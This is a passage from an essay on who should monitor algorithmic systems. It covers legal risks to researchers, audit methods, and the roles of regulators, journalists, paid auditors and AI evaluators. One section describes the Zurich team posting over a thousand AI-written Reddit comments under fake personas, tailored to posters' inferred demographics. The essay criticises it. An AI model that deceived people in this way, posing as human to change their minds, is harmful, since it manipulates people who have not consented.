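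The technical part may well matter more in practice, as the Ad Observatory found with Facebook.

Companies have partly adopted legal protections for researchers. OpenAI widened its existing promise to security researchers to include academic research on model safety. Other firms can adopt HackerOne's standard promise not to sue, but no comparable standard protects testers' accounts.

A safe harbour is another form of permission from the company, and companies that expect bad news have the least reason to give it. OpenAI's promise would not protect the database researcher if the hiring company had made none. In the EU, the DSA gives researchers who study large platforms a firmer legal basis.

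### Pressure from governments

In the United States, politicians have also made this work riskier. In 2023 a House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research amounted to censorship. Under pressure from the inquiry, demands for documents and private lawsuits, the observatory lost its funding and leaders and wound down.

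One of those lawsuits, *Hines v. Stamos*, accused the observatory's staff and others of running a mass censorship programme around elections. A judge dismissed it in July 2026, after three years. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) argued that the suit had by then succeeded in silencing people. An appeal court upheld the dismissal on 24 November, according to DiResta's *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026), but the observatory has not reopened. DiResta was one of the researchers the suit accused, so she is hardly neutral, but the courts did side with her.

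The State Department has used immigration law against foreigners it links to "censorship" of Americans, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials responsible for such "censorship", and the memorandum behind the policy covered any foreigner "complicit" in it. A cable in December told officials who handle visas for skilled workers to check applicants' work histories for fact-checking, content moderation, and trust and safety work, and to try to find applicants with that experience ineligible.

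On 23 December, less than three weeks after the EU fined X, Rubio barred five people from the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk about penalties under EU law
- Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which had rated news sites for their risk of disinformation
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse

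Rubio said the five had led efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing views they opposed. CCDH publishes research, but it also presses companies and their advertisers to act on its findings, and people who think platforms already remove too much see that as an attack on free speech. None of the five was working as a university researcher. An academic who only measures what a feed shows has less reason to fear being on the next list than someone who campaigns to have particular posts removed.

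That distinction gives noncitizens limited comfort because the cable's categories were so broad. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which formed in 2022 after Facebook's dispute with the New York researchers, has about 500 members in 47 countries. It told the court that some noncitizen members had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or stayed away from conferences, and that a few planned to leave the country. It said American members had lost collaborators as a result. These are the coalition's own accounts, but the members had obvious reasons to react this way.

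The coalition sued in March 2026. On 14 July the court suspended the policy while the case continues, because it thought the coalition was likely to show that the government was burdening speech based on viewpoint. On 4 November the court granted the coalition's request to clarify what the suspension covers, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

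Ahmed, a permanent resident of the United States, has been less successful. On 8 September a New York judge dismissed his own suit against deportation. Singh and Raymond (2026) report in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* that she said he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them. Her ruling could lead to his detention, although she said she would leave an earlier order against it in place for now.

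A noncitizen in the United States who monitors algorithmic systems now risks losing the right to live there. Few accounts of duty would require anyone to take that risk to find out whether a ranking is unfair.

### The Zurich experiment

Researchers can also do wrong themselves. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive AI could be on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team posted more than a thousand AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to real people. Some were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another AI model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them.

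Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and the forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments. The team told the moderators only after the experiment ended. When the moderators told the members in April 2025, there was an outcry, and Reddit threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

The researchers were justified in studying the question, but not in studying it this way. Political campaigns and foreign governments could use AI in the same way, so the public has an interest in knowing how well it works. People who knew they were talking to a machine would have reacted differently, but the team could have recruited volunteers, told them that some of their debate partners might be AI, and explained everything afterwards. Nobody would then have confided in an invented rape victim, though the results would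 have been a little less natural.

A university ethics committee had reviewed the project. It advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. *The Ethics of Consent* (Fiesler, Vitak and Zimmer, 2025) connects the case with older disputes about research without consent, bots that pose as people, and how to inform large numbers of participants afterwards, so the team can't claim that nobody had thought about these problems.

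It is consistent to defend sock-puppet audits and condemn the Zurich team, though both use fake accounts, because they deceive different parties. A fake teenager's account that watches videos deceives the software of a company, which is responsible for what that software does. The Zurich team deceived ordinary people who had done nothing that called for investigation, and tried to change their minds. Fictitious job applications fall in between, since a recruiter may spend time on them.

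Such an experiment also harms other researchers, because members who have been fooled once may suspect every new account or refuse to donate data to anyone. This is part of the harm to research that the fourth premise concerns, and it falls mostly on people who did not run the experiment.

### Limits an audit should respect

The burden an audit imposes depends heavily on its design, so the same question can be acceptable to study with one method but not another.

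| Method | Who bears the cost | How to keep it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Scraping public pages** | The site, and people who posted | Request pages slowly, and discard names and anything else the study doesn't need |
| **Artificial accounts that only watch** | Mainly the operator | Don't post, vote or contact anyone |
| **Fictitious job applications** | Recruiters who read them | Send as few as the statistics require, and withdraw them quickly |
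| **A browser extension** | Volunteers, and others who appear in their feeds | Get the volunteers' consent, and remove other people's details before sending anything |
| **Changing what people see or believe** | The people themselves | Get their consent first, and explain the study afterwards |

Some of these precautions take little time. A program that copies 2,000 pages at one page every five seconds finishes in under three hours and is unlikely to affect a large site noticeably. Fake applications can burden other people more. If the software passed 100 invented candidates on to real employers and a recruiter spent ten minutes on each, the audit would use up nearly 17 hours of recruiters' time, and some real applicants might lose an interview. The database researcher avoids this by using her own made-up vacancy, provided that she hides it from real job seekers or closes it before any of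 them apply.

A researcher should try permitted routes first if they could answer the question in reasonable time, and should not access anything behind a password she has no right to use. If the company tells her to stop, she should get legal advice before collecting more data. Someone outside the project should review the plan and have the power to stop it, since advice alone did not restrain the Zurich team. The senior researcher should open the accounts in her own name, so that if the company sues, it sues her and not the student who wrote the program.

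Finally, she should describe her methods when she publishes, including any terms she broke. Fiesler and colleagues note that researchers have a reason to leave out violations, because reporting them amounts to an admission. But other teams can't repeat an audit without knowing how it worked, and users can't object to a use of their data they don't know about.

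## Whether other watchers are better placed

Academics accept legal risk, delay and expense to learn things that a company's own staff could look up in an afternoon. This effort makes sense only if nobody else monitors the systems well enough, which is the fifth premise in the case for monitoring. If a regulator, a newspaper or the company itself would find the same harm anyway, the database researcher has little reason to leave her own field to look for it.

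At least six other kinds of watcher already find faults in algorithmic systems. The entries below are generalisations, and all have exceptions.

| | Access | Skill | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company staff** | Everything the company records | High | Low, since the employer can block publication | Can test before release |
| **Paid auditors** | What the client agrees to show | Varies | Weak if the client chooses and pays them | Usually yearly under the DSA |
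| **Regulators** | Can demand internal records | Growing, but staff are few | High towards companies | Often years |
| **Journalists** | Public systems and leaked documents | Strong on investigation, mixed on statistics | High | Days to months |
| **Users** | What they see themselves | Varies | High, though some have a stake | Hours to years |
| **Insiders who leak** | Whatever records they can reach | Know what the records mean | They choose what to release | Often years late |
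| **Academics** | Mostly from outside | High in measurement | Varies by project | Months to years |

### Company staff and the auditors companies pay

A company's staff can test a system before anyone uses it, but they tend to find only the faults they think to look for, even when nobody is hiding any. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. Once the software was in use, the team learned that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

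Staff who find a problem may not be free to publish it. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Outsider Oversight* that Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later proved central to the company's plans.

The DSA tries to make up for this by requiring the largest platforms to assess their own risks and pay an outside auditor to check their compliance. In its 2026 assessment, Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

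A paid auditor can therefore give a client a bad rating, but the first one evidently didn't persuade this client to change its policy. Scott and Jahangir also warn that the assessments and audits don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe. X, for example, is under investigation over the risk that its Grok chatbot generated sexual images of people without their consent. In its risk assessment, X acknowledges that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats them as something people make elsewhere.

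Studies of other industries suggest that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firm they inspected. Drivers who can choose their own car inspector tend to choose a lenient one. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient towards firms they had inspected before.

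Software audits have had similar problems. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit and controlled its scope. The auditor reviewed the documents for one of the company's assessments but didn't independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue required anyone who wanted the results to sign a confidentiality agreement. The database researcher couldn't reasonably conclude from an audit like this that someone else had already tested the hiring software.

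### What users notice

Shen and colleagues call it *everyday algorithm auditing* when users detect and investigate a system's faults during ordinary use. They collected 15 cases and studied four closely. An audit typically begins when someone notices something odd and tells others. The users then propose and test explanations, and sometimes the company changes the system.

In September 2020 a white Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a black colleague. Twitter's software, which cropped previews to the most "interesting" part of an image, showed only him. He swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Other users joined in. One posted a long image with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that the software might be responding to McConnell's red tie, so users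 swapped it with Obama's blue one, and the preview still showed McConnell.

The Twitter users who tested the site's automatic cropping used the matched-input method in public, and most of them were not researchers. Twitter had said it tested the software for bias before using it. After press coverage of the users' findings, the company said it would rely less on automatic cropping. The users' pictures were not a random sample, so they couldn't be used to estimate how often the fault occurred, but Twitter didn't need that figure to decide to act.

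Most everyday audits have less effect. In January 2019 a user noticed that the same cropping software had cut off the heads of two women in a picture while keeping those of two men. Few people joined in, and little happened. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything found that the site recorded their overall score as 2.5 out of 10. A hotel that half its guests thought deserved 0 and the other half 10 would have averaged 6.25 instead of 5. The guests had shown that the scores were distorted, but they could only describe the problem in their reviews. The site later lowered the minimum to 1.

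By contrast, small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They attracted far more publicity and filed many lawsuits, which failed for lack of scientific evidence. The attention an everyday audit gets is evidently a poor guide to whether the complaint is right.

Users can only report what they notice. They could see the cropping fault in a single picture, but a woman who is never shown a job advertisement has no evidence to post. People also differ in how readily they complain. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods in the United States are less likely to report problems in their streets. A watcher who relied on complaints would probably hear least from some of the people who most need protection.

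Complaints are still a good way to decide where to look. Complaints about American nursing homes, for instance, predicted how the homes performed at later inspections.

### Journalists and leaked documents

O'Neil complained that journalists expose faults mostly after a disaster. Journalists also run their own tests, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) links to two more recent examples. NPR, the American public broadcaster, asked ChatGPT about competitive elections to the House of Representatives and found that about half of the answers cited a network of websites posing as local news outlets. The technology news site 404 Media bought advertisements inside ChatGPT and showed that advertisers can target people by email address, phone number or conversation topic.

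Both tests needed only ordinary access, and either could have been the start of an academic study. A newsroom can publish such a result without waiting for reviewers, but it seldom has a reason to repeat the test every month for five years or to report that it found nothing wrong.

Confidential documents can reveal things that no outside test would. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review of changes meant to stop the feed from repeatedly showing people harmful subjects. TikTok had withheld the changes from a control group of about 10% of its users, including Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Researchers with artificial accounts could have measured what the feed recommended to a teenager, but they couldn't have learned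 that the company was withholding a safeguard from some users.

However, leaked documents usually emerge late. The public learned about Facebook's weighting of angry reactions two years after the company noticed the problem. Leaks also depend on an insider having the evidence and the courage to release it, so no one can plan a monitoring programme around them.

### The European Commission's case against TikTok

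On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the DSA through the "rabbit hole effect" of its "For You" feed. The more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. The Commission believes TikTok did not properly assess this risk or do enough to reduce it. TikTok disputes the findings. If they are confirmed, it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

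This seriously challenges the fifth premise, because the Commission used powers that no academic has to investigate the kind of question that Ana's feed raises. Officials told reporters that they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. Martin reports that psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers helped them study some 20,000 videos. The investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, since the suspected harm comes from repetition. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

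The public account of this evidence doesn't mention academic studies. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission's short notice of the finding, cites no evidence. Bot Mutiny quotes the full press release at length on how the feed works and why TikTok's safeguards fall short, but mentions no studies. The case file isn't public, so academic work may have informed it, and some of the experts may have held university posts. The Commission did draw on academic work in its February 2026 case against TikTok's addictive design. Euronews (2026) reported that investigators had examined scientific research on behavioural addiction along with the company's data and risk assessments.

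A university could have done some of the investigation. A well-funded team could analyse 20,000 videos, and one official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". But academics lacked the power to demand the internal documents and make TikTok answer.

The Commission also has weaknesses as a watcher. Officials said they had spent two and a half years developing their tools for investigating platforms. They keep the methods secret so that companies can't prepare for them, but this also prevents anyone else from repeating the tests. Officials also described the case as a "scene setter" for the KIDS Act, a law the Commission proposed in September that would stop platforms from relying only on engagement to recommend content to children. The Commission therefore has a stake in the finding. The finding may still be right, but that stake is a reason for people who don't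 work for the Commission or TikTok to test the same feed.

Regulators can also overlook a problem until someone else points it out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested face recognition software for years without comparing its accuracy across demographic groups. It published those comparisons in 2019, after the *Gender Shades* audit. Raji and colleagues treat the earlier omission as a failure of public auditing.

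### Munger's case for disclosure

Kevin Munger thinks that academic study is the wrong basis for governing social media, however well academics do it. His example is the 2020 election study with Meta, which he considers the best that empirical social science has produced on the subject. Munger's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An experiment on a platform gives a precise estimate of what one change did at one time.
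2. Platforms change so quickly that nobody can repeat the experiment under the same conditions.
3. So a regulator who waits for academic results will learn about a platform that no longer exists.
4. The law should therefore make platforms characterise and disclose their own effects.

A simple calculation shows how much the second step matters. Suppose a feed has a 40% chance each year of changing enough to overturn a study's result. The chance that the result still holds after *t* years is 0.6ᵗ. That is 77% after six months but only 22% after three years, which is about how long the first papers from the 2020 study took to appear. (A regulator who takes years over a case has the same problem unless it keeps repeating its tests.)

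Munger also objects that the papers used "echo chamber" inconsistently. Some meant the share of posts that come from like-minded sources, and others meant how people's social circles select what they see. Precise estimates are hard to combine if they measure different things. He also notes that Meta spent the equivalent of about 0.019% of its 2023 revenue on the project, which suggests that the company could afford to learn far more about itself. He would therefore change the ethical question from whether to permit experiments on users to whether the law should require them.

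The third step of his argument is too strong, because some findings outlast a particular version of the software. Researchers have known for years that predicting what people will click on can promote things that are bad for them, and this is still a useful guide to where to look. But he seems right that a regulator can't learn what Facebook does to people today from a 2020 academic study, and that the company is in the best position to find out.

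TikTok's 2025 risk assessment illustrates a different weakness of disclosure. The DSA already requires something like the self-examination Munger wants, although it doesn't oblige platforms to run experiments. In the assessment, TikTok acknowledges that repeatedly seeing similar videos may harm people even if each video follows the platform's rules. It says it breaks up such sequences with "dispersion" models, and it rates the remaining risk as medium.

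Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that the evidence doesn't support that rating. TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category of "online engagement risks", so readers can't tell how it judged rabbit holes. It didn't state how much repetition it tolerates. It also supported the rating with figures on how many rule-breaking videos it removed. But dispersion is meant for videos that don't break the rules, so TikTok could promptly remove every forbidden video and still fill Ana's feed with dieting posts.

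A company can therefore disclose a great deal without answering the question that matters. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, conceded a similar point in September 2026 about its safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The natural reply to Munger is to require disclosure and have outsiders check it. Tax offices already work this way, and Raji and colleagues note that people are far more likely to pay the tax they owe when banks and employers also report their income. Outsiders wouldn't need to check everything. If a platform published 200 figures about its feed and ten were false, a team that rechecked 30 at random would have about an 81% chance of catching at least one. This would take much less work than measuring all 200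 from scratch, though the team would need some evidence that didn't come from the platform, such as donated feeds. Rechecking also wouldn't help with figures the platform had chosen not to publish, so someone other than the platform should decide which figures to include.

### Proposals for permanent watchdogs

Several people have proposed permanent bodies for this work, so that it doesn't depend on which professor happens to take an interest. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, called for independent oversight of algorithms in the journal *PNAS* in 2016. Slides from a talk he gave in London in 2017 set out three forms of it:

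- **Planning oversight** examines a system before anyone uses it. On the radio programme Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, Shneiderman compared it to a zoning board that reviews the plans of a house before anyone builds it.
- **Continuous monitoring** follows a system while it is in use, somewhat as the US Federal Reserve watches banks.
- **Retrospective analysis** investigates after something has gone wrong. The model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

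In *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?*, Shneiderman (2023) later asked whether the United States needed a board for algorithms modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. He also considered giving the work to existing federal agencies, having the big accounting firms audit algorithms as they audit accounts, or letting insurers set safety guidance as they do for the construction industry.

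The comparison with plane crashes is limited because everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, and investigators only have to find out why. When hiring software wrongly rejects a thousand older applicants, the harm can go unnoticed, and a board that waited for accidents might never open a case. Retrospective analysis of hidden harms works only if somebody else is monitoring continuously, which is the most expensive of the three forms.

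Raji and colleagues offer a more detailed design, based on a survey of 13 existing audit schemes that cover things like nursing homes, organic food and company accounts. They recommend:

- a national system where anyone can report harm from an algorithm, which would help auditors decide what to examine;
- an oversight board to set standards and discipline auditors, with auditors chosen by a regulator or paid from a central fund;
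- access for vetted auditors, if necessary through an interface that lets them test a model without receiving a copy;
- training and accreditation for auditors;
- a public register with at least a summary of every audit.

They admit that their evidence comes from many different industries and is necessarily selective. It is also unclear how well the parts of their proposal would work separately, since access may be of little use to an auditor who isn't independent. But the proposal addresses the faults in HireVue's audit, where the company controlled the scope and the publicity.

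Raji and colleagues object to giving only academics special access. They would also accredit public interest groups, law firms and journalists, because academics may concentrate on questions that are new to their field and neglect what affected communities need to know. Platform audits have neglected most languages other than English, which supports this concern.

*AI observatories* are a looser version of the same idea. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin describes them as independent institutions that track where AI systems are used and whom they affect. Their members typically include researchers, civil society groups, policymakers and affected communities. According to HIIG's *Algorithms under scrutiny*, regulators tend to react after the event, company audits aim to limit liability, and academics have incentives to publish in prestigious journals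 when timely help would be more useful. An observatory could fill the gap by collecting evidence and passing it to people who can act on it.

HIIG's examples are less persuasive than the idea. The OECD's observatory tracks national AI policies in 69 countries, and the European Commission's AI Watch follows markets and capabilities. Both are useful, but neither tests whether a welfare office's software treats migrants fairly. HIIG argues that an observatory could have exposed SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, before a court ruled that it violated human rights. That is plausible, but HIIG gives no example of an observatory doing this. It acknowledges that many observatories have precarious budgets and no enforcement powers, and that governments or companies that fund them may press them to soften their criticism.

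An observatory doesn't have to replace academics, since universities lead the Canadian one that HIIG cites. Such an observatory may be one way for universities to meet a collective duty, with permanent staff who don't need every test to produce a new journal article.

### Who tests general-purpose AI

The fifth premise is weakest for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, because specialist organisations now do much of the testing. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute have tested leading models before release, and security startups such as Gray Swan test AI agents for misbehaviour. Short tests are less suited to harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependency.

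Some evaluators are getting much closer access than academics have had. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic is giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the law require AI developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes the requirement to admit evaluators as "Embedded Evaluators With Employee-Like Access".

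An embedded evaluator could see tests that a company had left out of its published reports, which would partly solve the problem Amodei admitted to. But as long as access is voluntary, the evaluator has the same "independence by permission" that Wagner saw in Meta's election study. A law requiring access would stop the company from ending the arrangement when it disliked the results. Even so, an evaluator who works in the same office for years may become more lenient, as the auditors of suppliers did. Evaluators who hope to sell testing to AI companies also have a conflict of interest.

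Academics are mostly outside these arrangements. They generally use commercial models as any customer does, by sending queries and reading the answers. Safe harbours give some of them limited protection, and ChatGPT's designation under the DSA may let them request more access. They have much better access to models whose developers publish the *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with enough computing power can examine or retrain such a model without permission, so academics can study how models work and develop tests that others later apply to closed ones.

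Trying to match the specialists at testing each new commercial model would be a poor use of most academics' time. They would start later, have less access and finish after the next model was released. A university team could contribute more by checking whether the specialists' tests measure what they are supposed to.

### What academics still do best

The watchers rarely work alone, so ranking them overall is misleading. A user notices a problem, a journalist publicises it, a researcher measures it, and a regulator makes the company respond. It is more useful to ask what would have been missing without the academics. Probably very little would have been missing in the case of Twitter's cropping software. But without academic work on face classification, there would have been no evidence of the kind that led several companies to improve their products, and perhaps no government comparisons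 of demographic groups.

Academics are particularly good at turning one person's experience into a measurement. Shen and colleagues point out that several famous audits began with a researcher using a product in the ordinary way. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, searched for her own name on Google and saw an advertisement linking it to an arrest record. Joy Buolamwini found that face analysis software she needed for a project couldn't detect her face unless she wore a white mask. Many other people must have had such experiences and posted complaints. Sweeney and Buolamwini then tested many names and faces, which showed that the problems weren't flukes. Such testing matters most for harms by omission, because an individual user sees no sign of them.

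Academics also produce methods and standards that the other watchers use. An industry standard for face analysis software draws directly on *Gender Shades*. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. They also cite a trial in which training and peer review made inspections more accurate. Auditors of algorithms will probably need similar training and review, and journalists and leakers seem unlikely to be paid to provide it.

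A third task for academics is to check the other watchers. A regulator may want a finding that supports its new law, a paid auditor wants to keep its client, and campaigners may have the facts wrong, as Yelp's critics possibly did. Academics have biases too, but their profession rewards them for refuting other people's results, at least well-known ones.

Finally, academics can study questions that have no client, no deadline and no obvious lawbreaker, such as whether years of using a companion chatbot make people lonelier. A newspaper can't wait ten years for the answer, and a regulator usually needs a suspected breach before it opens a case.

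This gives academics little reason to duplicate the Commission's work on TikTok or the specialists' tests of the newest models. The gap in oversight is much larger for software that ranks job applicants. Applicants can't compare their results, the DSA's audits don't cover the software, and the vendor may control any audit it pays for. If the database researcher wants the least risk of repeating others' work, she should start with hiring software.
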